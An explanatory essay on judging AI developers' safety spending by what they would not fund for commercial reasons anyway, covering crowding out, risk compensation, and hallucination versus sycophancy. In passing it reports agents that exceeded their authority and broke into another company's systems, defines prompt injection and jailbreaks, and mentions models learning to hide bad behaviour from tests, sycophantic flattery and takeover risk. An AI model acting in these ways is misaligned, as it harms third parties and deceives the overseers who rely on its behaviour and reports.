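# Commercially motivated AI safety work and the counterfactual criterion for safety investment

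## What it means for safety work to be funded anyway

AI safety work is research and engineering that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. AI companies fund a good deal of this work, and much of what they fund also makes their products easier to sell. For example, a chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer and a better product. Under the counterfactual criterion, a company earns credit only for safety work that it would not have funded for commercial reasons anyway.

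People mostly apply the rule to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for computing power, so the list of companies changes as the technology does. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are close rivals near the top of that list. According to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and raised more than $107 billion when it went public in November.

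### Who gives credit, and why the amount matters

Safety credit is recognition a developer gets for safety work. It can be a grade, a share of spending that counts towards a target, a donation, or public trust. The people who give it want different things from it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded against absolute standards, so a company can raise its grade either through better scores on safety benchmarks, which business customers care about, or through work such as supporting outside safety research, which few customers would notice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades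 to general readers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented them to business readers as a question about the governance of their suppliers, and warned that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

The reason a product is safe hardly matters to someone choosing one. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index for such people that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A hospital that wants a model that does not invent dosages does not need to ask whether the developer would have fixed the fault anyway.

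A donor needs to ask whether safety research would be funded anyway, because a donation achieves little if a developer was about to pay for the same research. It may even lead the developer to cut its own budget, which economists call crowding out. Regulators have a similar problem, since a rule that compels companies to do what they already do only changes their paperwork. If a government or an industry body wanted developers to devote a fixed share of their spending to safety, someone would have to decide which spending counts.

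Job-seekers use safety credit to choose an employer. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, gives the example of Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later described the work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving. Members of the public have less evidence to judge by. Anthropic built its reputation on the promise that safe AI matters more than winning the commercial race, but legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) thought that the demands of a public company may cloud decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. The public would like to know how a developer will behave when safety costs it money, and a long record of safety work that paid for itself is rather weak evidence of that.

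### Why a selfish developer would still pay for safety

A developer that cared only about its own interests would still fund some safety work, because it would recoup the money through five channels.

- **Sales.** Customers pay for systems they can rely on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, as Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relayed.
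- **Liability.** People who suffer harm can sue. Families have brought wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed self-harm, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it too could face lawsuits over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.
- **Regulation.** Governments can fine a developer or keep its product off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its public release, citing national security.
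- **Reputation.** A bad incident can drive away customers and investors who had no part in it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises Anthropic's own warning that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand, its business and its financial results.
- **Recruitment.** Some skilled researchers prefer to work where they think colleagues take the dangers seriously, as Coxon did. A developer that loses its good name may have to pay more to hire them, or do without.

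These channels work best when the person harmed is a customer, who can complain, leave or sue under a contract. They work less well for third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customer. Someone who uses an image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a classmate may be a satisfied user, and the classmate isn't a customer who could leave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use intimate imagery made without consent as their example of a market failure, where the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. They add that incentives to invest in safety are weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source.

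Lawsuits and bad press can shift some of that cost back to the developer, but how much is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because the model developer, the application builder, the business that deploys the application and the user may all share responsibility for one harmful output.

### The commercial baseline and additional work

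The commercial baseline, written B, is the safety work that a developer would fund from self-interest alone, with all five channels counted. In money terms, it is the level of safety spending at which the developer expects the highest profit over the long run. If S is everything the developer actually spends on safety, then additional work is the difference:

A = S − B

Suppose one developer spends $100 million a year on safety and would have spent $80 million of that for commercial reasons anyway. The $80 million is its baseline, and the other $20 million is additional work. A smaller rival spends $60 million with a baseline of $30 million, so its additional work is $30 million. The smaller company ranks higher under the counterfactual criterion despite spending less in total. Now suppose a new law requires the larger company to do $15 million of its additional work. Its baseline rises to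 $95 million and its additional work falls to $5 million, although the work itself has not changed. The baseline changes with laws, customers and recent scandals.

The subtraction can also hide changes in what the money funds. A developer with a baseline of $80 million, all of it for reliability, might move $10 million of that into studying whether future models might deceive their makers. Total spending would still equal the baseline, so A would be zero, even though the developer would be funding $10 million of research that a purely commercial developer would not have funded, and $10 million less reliability work. It is therefore usually better to apply the criterion project by project and treat A as a summary.

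Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers a worked model of something close to B. One provider rents its model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that want a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational loss or the penalty. The provider, in the main version of the model, suffers neither. Its profit is simply:

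provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − safety investment

The provider first sets its safety investment, then bargains with each agency over the fee, and each agency then decides how much further safety training to buy for itself. Even with no reputation or liability at stake, the provider has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the provider can bargain for part of the saving. The baseline can therefore be above zero because of sales alone. But the provider receives only part of the value it creates, so Tsoy finds that it may invest less than would be best for the whole industry's profits, let alone for the industry and consumers together.

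The model covers only fairly ordinary failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which more training data can reduce at a predictable rate. Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks. The model also cannot be used to calculate B for any real company. Outsiders can sometimes learn roughly what a developer spends on safety, but they cannot observe what it would have spent if its executives cared only about money. Buyers of carbon offsets face the same difficulty when they pay to preserve a forest, because they have to judge whether it would otherwise have been cut down.

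### Three readings of the criterion

People who argue about whether a developer "really" deserves credit often have different questions in mind.

One question is whether the people responsible did the work to protect others or to make money. We ordinarily judge a person's character this way, and the question makes sense for a job-seeker who wants to know what future colleagues are like. But motive is a poor guide to what the work added. An engineer may fix false medical answers because she worries about the harm they could do, even though her company would soon have assigned someone else to fix them.

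Under the counterfactual criterion, safety work belongs to the baseline if a developer with the same customers, staff, legal exposure and public image, but no concern for anyone outside the company, would have paid for it. The sincerity of the people who did the work does not change this.

A third question is whether the company gave up profit. Safety work can meet the counterfactual criterion without any sacrifice, although sacrifice is attractive as evidence because it seems hard to fake. A company may fund a project that no commercial manager would have approved and then find that the results save it money. The project is still additional, even though it made the company richer. Work funded by an outside grant can also be additional while the developer sacrifices nothing. Companies also have reasons to describe their sacrifices differently to different audiences. In *Anthropic Files Its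 S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That is roughly what one would expect in a document written for prospective shareholders, and a recruiting page would presumably take another tone.

A real decision shows how the three can give different results. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the company forfeited the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The same questions apply to this refusal of revenue as to safety research. Suppose Anthropic's stated motive was sincere, but a purely selfish Anthropic would also have refused because it expected the publicity to win customers and keep researchers from leaving. Suppose too that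 those gains never arrived. Then the motive was good and the company lost profit, but the refusal earns no credit under the counterfactual criterion because it would have happened anyway.

In another version of the story, a selfish Anthropic would have signed the contract, but the real one refused on principle, and the refusal proved so popular that profits rose. The refusal would then earn full credit under the counterfactual criterion, but none under the test of sacrifice because the company gained from it. Both versions fit the public facts about the contract. Choosing between them would require knowing what the company's leaders expected at the time and what they would have done if they had cared less about the principle.

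### The cases

The criterion is much easier to state than to apply, so it helps to try it on particular kinds of work. The examples below differ in who wants the work done.

Some safety work has paying customers. Businesses that rely on a model's answers want fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. They also want agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, to stay within the authority they have been given. One threat to that is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page make a model act against the user it is working for. The agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 are a harder case than hallucination, because an agent that breaks into someone else's computer system harms a third party as well as embarrassing its owner.

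In other cases, some customers object to safety work. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their own interests, and users do not always welcome its removal. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. To stop jailbreaks, developers often add a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. A classifier that is too cautious also blocks harmless requests, and the users it interrupts may benefit little because the protection is mostly for other people. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are a direct example of this conflict.

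The remaining case is safety research with no obvious customer, such as early work on controlling models more capable than any now on sale. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons to suspect that companies undersupply such exploratory research: the costs come up front, and much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors who can read the results for free. The baseline should be lowest here, and work that would not otherwise be funded should be easiest to find, unless the research attracts enough good publicity and good recruits to pay for itself.

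## The economic argument that commercially useful safety work adds little

The commercial baseline depends partly on what other people do. When a donor's money crowds out a developer's own safety spending, the developer can use the savings to make its models more capable, in which case the donor has in effect paid for capabilities. If companies generally respond like this, donors, independent researchers and even a company's own employees achieve very little by supplying the kind of safety work that companies already want.

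### Where a selfish company stops spending

A company can spend each dollar on safety or on capabilities, meaning the research and computing power that let its models do more. The first dollars spent on safety earn a lot because they fix the faults most likely to drive customers away or lead to lawsuits. Later dollars earn less because the remaining faults are rarer and cost the company less. A profit-maximizing company therefore spends on safety until the next dollar would earn as much in capabilities.

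Invented numbers make it easier to see what follows. With all amounts in millions of dollars a year, let the commercial value of spending s on safety be:

V(s) = 300 · ln(1 + s/50)

The natural logarithm, ln, rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The value of one more dollar is the slope of the curve:

V′(s) = 300 / (50 + s)

If a company has spent s dollars on safety and the next dollar earns 300 / (50 + s) dollars, then the first dollar earns $6, and after $50 of spending the next earns $3. If a dollar spent on capabilities always earns $2, the company stops spending on safety when 300 / (50 + s) = 2, at s = 100. That $100 earns about $330, compared with $200 if spent on capabilities, so the budget makes sense even to an executive who cares only about profit.

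How much the company spends on safety depends on the returns to both safety and capabilities. If competition raised the return on capabilities to $3 per dollar, the company would cut its safety spending to 50, even though safety was worth as much to it as before.

Now an outsider supplies 20 worth of identical safety work for free. The company still wants a total of 100, so it pays for 80 and moves the other 20 into capabilities, where it earns 40. The company would offset any donation up to 100 in the same way. If a donor gave 120, the company would spend nothing of its own on safety, and only the last 20 would add to the total.

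Outside work rarely fits a company's needs so exactly. If each outside dollar replaces only half a dollar of the company's own spending, the company spends 90 and the total rises to 110. Whether the extra 10 makes anyone safer depends on why the replacement was incomplete. If half of the donor's money went into protecting people whom the company had no reason to protect, society has gained 10 of safety work. But if the donor's researchers were half as productive as the company's, society has gained nothing, because it has spent more money for the same level of safety.

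The baseline can also rise suddenly. Suppose a serious incident convinces the company that failures will cost it more in lost customers, lawsuits and new laws. If the 300 in the formula becomes 450, the company now stops at 175. Something similar probably happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Before then, companies had little commercial reason to fund research on the gravest risks, so a donor who paid for it was unlikely to be replacing their money. A donor who makes the same grant now has more reason to worry that companies would have funded the work anyway.

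Companies may still spend too little on safety, because the company's curve leaves out harm to third parties. If counting that harm raises the 300 to 900, and a dollar of capabilities is still worth $2 to society, the best level of safety spending for society is 400. At the company's stopping point of 100, one more dollar of safety would be worth $6 to society. But a donor who tried to reach 400 with identical work would have to pay for all 400, because the company would stop contributing long before then. In this simple model, a law that made the company pay for the harm it causes to others would raise its safety spending from 100 to 400 without any donation.

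### Replacing an employee

The same reasoning applies to jobs. If a researcher turns down a job training models to refuse harmful requests, the company will hire someone else, because it wants the work done. If she takes the job, she contributes only the difference between what she achieves and what her replacement would have achieved.

Her effect could even be slightly negative. Suppose she is unusually talented and accepts $1 million a year because she cares about safety, while an equally talented person without that concern would have cost $1.5 million. She saves the company $500,000 a year, which it will probably spend on capabilities. This matters little while safety budgets are small compared with the companies' other spending. Someone who trusts her employer to use the money well might count the saving as a benefit.

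A much bigger problem with the argument is that her replacement might not do the same job. Executives tend to judge safety work by results they can measure, such as how often a model misbehaves in a test. An employee who only wants a good score can get rid of the bad behaviour in the test without fixing its cause. At worst, the model learns to hide the behaviour. A colleague who worries about what the model will do once it is more capable would look for the cause, even if the score was already good enough. The two may cost the company the same and report the same quarterly results, but the committed employee still makes a difference, even though the company would have filled the post either way.

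That difference is hard to estimate. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an older forum post, guessed that people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, produced about 70% of the value in the field. The commenter thought that the core problems need very focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with them. This is one person's guess, made when the field was much smaller, and members of a movement tend to rate its work highly. Still, if the guess was even roughly right, counting safety researchers or dollars would have been a poor way to measure what each group added.

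Another reason to take such a job, apart from the work itself, is that an employee can argue with colleagues about the risks or give away much of a large salary.

### Companies that do not behave like the model

No company knows V(s) precisely. Executives can misjudge the danger for years and may raise safety spending enough only after something goes badly wrong. Suppose the most profitable level is 100 but the company spends 60, either because it underestimates the risks or because the finance department has set a cap. If an outsider adds 20, the total is 80, and another dollar of safety would still earn the company about $2.30. The company has no reason to cut its own spending, so the whole 20 is additional. Crowding out would begin only after the outsider had supplied 40. The gain might not last, though, since a company that underestimates its risks may later correct its estimate and raise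 its spending to 100 anyway.

A company might instead promise to spend 100 on safety and keep the promise. If an outsider then funds work on which the company had planned to spend 20, the company has to spend that 20 on another safety project. The value of the outsider's contribution therefore depends on whether the company has another good project available.

Companies may fund some safety research for reasons that have little to do with its results. A commenter on *AI safety has 12 months left* suggested that they might do it only to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. If so, free outside research would not displace it, because those researchers want a safety team at their own company. Under the definition of the commercial baseline, the company gets no credit for such a team, since recruitment is a selfish reason to fund safety. But a donor who funds similar research would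 not be wasting money. Whether a company deserves credit for its safety work is a separate question from whether outside research would crowd that work out.

Outsiders may also be unable to do the same work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the researcher David Krueger describes a common feeling that anyone who wants to work on the most advanced models has to join a company. According to the article, access varies even inside companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Poor access makes outside work a worse substitute for company work, which reduces crowding out, but it may also make the outside work less useful.

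The value of outside safety work also depends on timing. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) compares two cases. If a developer fixes its plans before outsiders contribute, all of their work adds to the total. If the outsiders move first, the developer can see what they have done and reduce its own effort. Real budgets fall somewhere between the two, because a company cannot rewrite its research programme every week but will not ignore a free solution for long. An outsider who solves a problem three years before a company would have done so gives users three years of protection, much more than one who is only two months ahead.

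Published work complicates the argument further, because every rival can use it. Suppose five identical companies would each have spent 20 on the same research. A donor who pays for it once and publishes the results frees 100 for capabilities across the industry, five times the size of the grant. But a small developer that would have spent only 10 gets 20 of safety work for free, and its users are safer. Publishing therefore does the most good where companies would otherwise have done very little, provided they use the results. If a technique slows products down, a careless company may ignore it and pull ahead of a cautious rival that adopts it.

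The effect also depends on whose money the outsider frees. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competition between developers who differ in how seriously they take the risk of disaster. When one developer sees almost no risk, it is typically better to subsidise its more safety-conscious competitor. When their beliefs are closer, the answer is unclear, and subsidising the less cautious developer is sometimes better. Free safety work is a kind of subsidy, so the money it releases is not necessarily harmful, but a donor would need to know a lot about both companies to be confident that it helps.

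### Cheaper safety and a larger safety budget

In the cases considered so far, the outsider gives the company finished work. An outsider could also invent a method that makes the company's own safety work more effective, and the economics of that are quite different.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts from a developer that can make its AI safer only by making it less useful, and that will accept only a limited loss of usefulness. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The loss might be money, but it might also be slower progress or a model that the developer decides not to release. Someone who wants more safety can then do one of two things:

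- improve the technology, so that each unit of lost usefulness buys more safety;
- increase the safety budget, so that the developer gives up more usefulness.

The invented company shows why better technology can avoid crowding out. Suppose an outsider publishes a method that doubles what every safety dollar achieves. The value of spending s becomes 300 · ln(1 + 2s/50), with slope 600 / (50 + 2s). Setting the slope equal to 2 gives s = 125. The company spends 25 more than before and gets as much safety as 250 used to buy. With a differently shaped curve, it might have spent less, but it would still have ended up with more safety, because safety had become cheaper relative to capabilities. The main exception is a method the company was about to invent itself, in which case the outsider saves it some research costs and, at best, a little time.

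How much the donor should worry about freed money depends on what the developer wants. Redwood describes a rushed but reasonable developer, which shares the donor's concerns but believes it would be disastrous for a competitor a year behind to catch up. This developer would use extra money much as the donor would. It may put part of the money back into safety, because each further step in capabilities matters less to it than the last. The invented company never does this, because its return on capabilities stays at $2 however much it spends. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice than in theory, because capability advances spread quickly between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

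Redwood's other case is a developer that puts much less weight on these risks but has to listen to people who care about them. The simplest example is valuable employees who can threaten to quit. The developer agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost, and the employees choose them. Suppose they can win changes costing 30, one of which costs 15. If an outsider finds a way to make that change for 5, the employees can spend the saved 10 on another demand, and none of it has to go to capabilities. The company would earn no credit for these changes under the counterfactual criterion, but the employees who demanded them might well deserve some.

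The model works less well when the pressure comes from people with other priorities. A company that wants to quiet angry employees will look for whatever calms them at the lowest cost. If outside assessors must justify their verdict to a particular audience, the company will work on what that audience finds convincing. Regulators have to choose safety measures in advance and prefer ones they can check, and lobbyists may change the rules before they take effect. A larger safety budget can then be spent on measures that look good but barely improve safety.

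In principle, a government could avoid this by limiting the yearly risk of an AI takeover and letting each company find the cheapest way to comply. Redwood considers such a rule very unlikely, because it expects companies to run risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year and thinks a government that believed those figures would act much more drastically. It suggests instead pressing companies to adopt particular measures, chosen partly for how easy they are to win. A popular measure that outsiders can easily check may achieve more than a technically better one that few people understand.

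### Could preventing small failures do harm?

A related political argument is that someone who prevents a visible failure may also prevent the safety effort it would have prompted. When an AI system fails in public, companies, governments and voters take the risks more seriously and put more effort into safety. As failures become rarer, people worry less and the effort declines.

This effect is different from crowding out. Even if a donor funds a project that no company would have funded, and the project works as planned, its success may weaken the pressure for other safety work. The invented company spent 75 more after an incident. If a donor's work adds 10 to total safety spending but lowers the chance of such an incident from 20% to 10%, it also reduces expected safety spending by 7.5. This calculation leaves out the people the incident would have harmed, a large omission that understates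 the value of the donor's work. It also leaves out any later years in which the company would have kept the higher budget, which would make the reduction in spending larger.

The thermostat is a poor guide to whether anyone is safe. People react to the failures they see, and an AI that hid its faults would give them little to react to. The reaction can also come late or go too far. Most importantly, the cycle requires failures that people survive and learn from, and if a future system were able to take control from humans, they might have no chance to recover from its first serious failure. Someone who expects that danger, and doubts that current efforts will be enough, may hope for a frightening but limited incident first, one that leads governments to agree on strict limits. On this view, preventing small failures could be harmful, though probably only mildly, because small incidents tend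 to prompt companies to do the same safety work anyway, and that work may then prevent the bigger incident that would have alarmed governments.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on accidents. Dai assumes that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a system while safety problems they can easily understand look unsolved, but might release it despite more obscure ones. Solving an easily understood problem then brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. For someone worried about human extinction, Dai argues, work on easily understood problems has low or even negative value, while drawing attention to an obscure problem is almost as good as solving it. Commercially useful safety work mostly deals with problems that companies can already see, so by this argument much of it would have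 low or negative value.

One reply is that leaders do not stop for visible problems. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If a company will release a model whether or not someone fixes a fault, fixing it protects users without making the release come sooner. Dai's argument then applies only to faults that would delay a release. Another commenter distrusted arguments that people should avoid doing something plainly good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that people who work on capabilities could make the same objection, since they too are building something that would be good if everyone else acted responsibly.

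Solving visible problems could also teach researchers something they will need later. According to Dai's summary, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, has argued that researchers may need to solve the problems of current models before they can solve harder ones. Some problems are also only partly visible, and people often come to understand such problems by trying to solve them.

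### When safer systems lead to more risk

Dai's argument is close to an older idea in economics called risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Trammell applies the idea to AI and distinguishes it from crowding out, because in risk compensation the developer responds to outside safety work by building or releasing something more powerful.

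In Trammell's model, C stands for how capable an AI is and how widely the developer releases it, and S for the amount of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer chooses C to make this as large as possible:

expected benefit = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Here k is how much the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is C = S − k whenever S is greater than k. If k is 10 and there are 20 units of safety work, the developer sets C at 10 and the chance of survival is about 61%. With 40 units, it sets C at 30 and the chance falls to about 47%, so doubling the safety work makes everyone less safe. If k were zero, the chance would stay at about 37% however much safety work anyone did.

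The numbers depend on the formula, which Trammell chose as an illustration, not as a description of any real developer. A developer can respond to better safety by going faster only if fear was holding it back. Trammell thought in 2024 that safety concerns were not holding developers back much, so the effect was probably weak, but that it could become strong once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. A commenter added that much technical safety work also shows people how large the risks are. Such work could reduce recklessness even where compensation would otherwise be strongest. The danger is greatest when a safety measure makes people feel much safer than it actually makes them.

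Engineers in most fields have not worried much about whether safety improvements lead people to take more risks. People who fitted seat belts did not first work out whether drivers would speed up. Safety work in most industries seems to have reduced risk overall, which is a good reason to doubt that this compensation usually cancels the benefit. AI may be different because car makers can learn from each crash and improve the next model, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. But for ordinary failures such as bad advice or a leaked password, the comparison with cars seems fair, and it would take strong evidence to justify leaving a known fault in place.

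Someone who accepts all of these arguments can still find safety work to fund. Methods for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty would add to what companies do, without making today's products fail less often. Political campaigning is another option, although companies can respond to that too, by spending more on lobbyists.

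## Hallucination and flattery, two faults that users judge differently

Hallucination is the clearest example of a safety fault that customers would pay a developer to fix. A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case has good reason to change suppliers, and so does a hospital whose transcription software adds sentences that nobody spoke. Sycophancy can mislead people just as badly, as when a model praises a business plan that will fail, but the person it misleads often enjoys the conversation and comes back. A developer that only gave customers what they liked would therefore put much more effort into reducing hallucination than into reducing sycophancy.

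### What a false answer costs the buyer

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. But survey respondents don't have to pay for what they ask for. A better reason to expect demand for truthful AI is that false answers can cost a business money.

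*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study hallucination, reports that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, fabricated misleading content in transcripts of medical conversations, and that an Air Canada chatbot misled a customer. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, add that hallucinations in legal documents have created significant liability risks. Clinics, airlines and law firms have reputations to protect and can switch to another developer. In Tsoy's model of the travel agencies, a developer that prevents such mistakes can bargain for part of what its customers save.

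Developers advertise their progress on hallucination. OpenAI wrote in *Why language models hallucinate* that GPT-5, its main model in August 2025, hallucinated significantly less, especially when it reasoned before answering, but still did so sometimes. However, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches, and promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch in future. A purely commercial developer might well have followed the old policy, since many customers would rather have a better model now that invents some facts than a more accurate one in six months.

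Strauss and colleagues think that companies neglect the subject. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included hallucination, medicine, finance and persuasion, compared with 6% of the academic ones. This is rather weak evidence about spending, because a company that finds a way to make its product more accurate than a rival's has good reason to keep it secret. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies increasingly keep their findings internal.

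### Why tests reward guessing

It is odd that hallucination has lasted so long if customers dislike it and developers want to sell to them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the way developers train and test their models. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would still produce some, because writing only valid sentences is in a sense harder than telling valid sentences from false ones. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a judge. The judge looks at the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, and calls the sentence valid if the probability is above a cutoff. They then imagine giving the judge a mixture of sentences, half of them valid and half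 random errors. Leaving out some small corrections, the result is:

share of the model's own sentences that are errors ≥ 2 × share of sentences the judge gets wrong

Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest for a model to get right. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date cannot distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining.

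The proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but customers would have no use for it. More capable models also avoid some errors. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A company would build a model that reasons well even if it had no interest in safety, so some of the reduction in hallucination is a by-product of greater capability.

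After pretraining, developers can train a model to admit when it is unsure. According to Kalai and colleagues, the standard tests used to compare models, called benchmarks, discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure scores better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

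Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Each will answer 60 questions correctly and has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 40. The cautious model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other model guesses, gets 10 of them right, and scores 70 despite making 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for mistakes and stating the charge in the question. The instructions ask for an answer only if the model is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, its expected score from answering is:

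p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

When p equals t, the second term also equals t, so the expected score for answering is zero. It is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t. If t is 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a 70% chance, the expected score is −0.2 points, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

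The same 100 answers score very differently as the threshold rises:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

At a threshold of 0.2 the guessing model still wins, as it should, because a one-in-four chance of being right is good enough for someone who asked for that level of confidence. A model that adjusted to the stated threshold could do well in every row by guessing in the top two and admitting ignorance in the others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call tests of this kind open-rubric evaluations in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work that *Nature* published in May 2026. They want to convert existing benchmarks to this form because special tests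 for hallucination rarely appear on the leaderboards that people read.

A developer can't fix this problem alone. If it trains its model to admit ignorance while the tests stay the same, the model will score below rivals' models that guess, and the developer may lose customers who choose models by leaderboard rank. If it persuades the people who run the benchmarks to change the scoring, all its rivals benefit without doing any of the work. Work on better tests is therefore more likely to be additional than work on making one company's product more accurate. A company could still have a selfish motive for improving the tests, because if its models already admit uncertainty well, it would gain from a test that rewards this.

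### Customers who would rather have an answer

Better tests would do less good if customers preferred a guess. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, makes this objection in the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that a model needs more computing power to work out how sure it is than to guess. *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports his prediction that users could quickly become frustrated and leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time.

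Xing may be right about a product that simply refused to answer three questions in ten. But a model that is unsure of someone's exact birthday can answer that they were born in the autumn, or ask a clarifying question. Kalai and colleagues mention both hedging and asking questions as ways to express uncertainty. Users might accept these more readily than a bare "I don't know", although this, like Xing's claim, is a guess.

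How much a customer should want a guess depends on what a mistake would cost. Let a right answer be worth v to the customer and let a wrong one cost c. An answer is worth having when p × v is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means that p must be above:

c / (v + c)

For someone settling an argument in a pub, a wrong answer might do a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold is then 20%, so the customer should want the model to guess quite freely. For a pharmacist, a wrong dose might do 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which puts the threshold at 99%. Lawyers and financial advisers usually have thresholds closer to the pharmacist's. If a model reports that it can't find a precedent, someone at the law firm can spend an hour looking for one, which is much less harmful than having to explain an invented case to a judge.

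This argument is based on what mistakes cost, and it isn't evidence of how much hospitals or banks actually pay for accuracy. A hospital may buy the cheaper product or trust the same leaderboards as everyone else. Still, a developer doesn't have to choose between the pharmacist and the person in the pub. If models learned to follow a stated confidence threshold, each customer could set its own. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a benchmark to use the real cost of each mistake, because that cost varies with the question, the application and the user. But a hospital knows much more about its own risks than a benchmark designer does.

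Most work on hallucination for buyers in medicine, law and finance probably belongs to the commercial baseline, because these buyers lose money when the model is wrong and employ people who can catch many of the errors. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix mistakes that consumers notice, such as directions to a restaurant that doesn't exist, but they have less reason to make a model admit ignorance when a confident guess would satisfy consumers.

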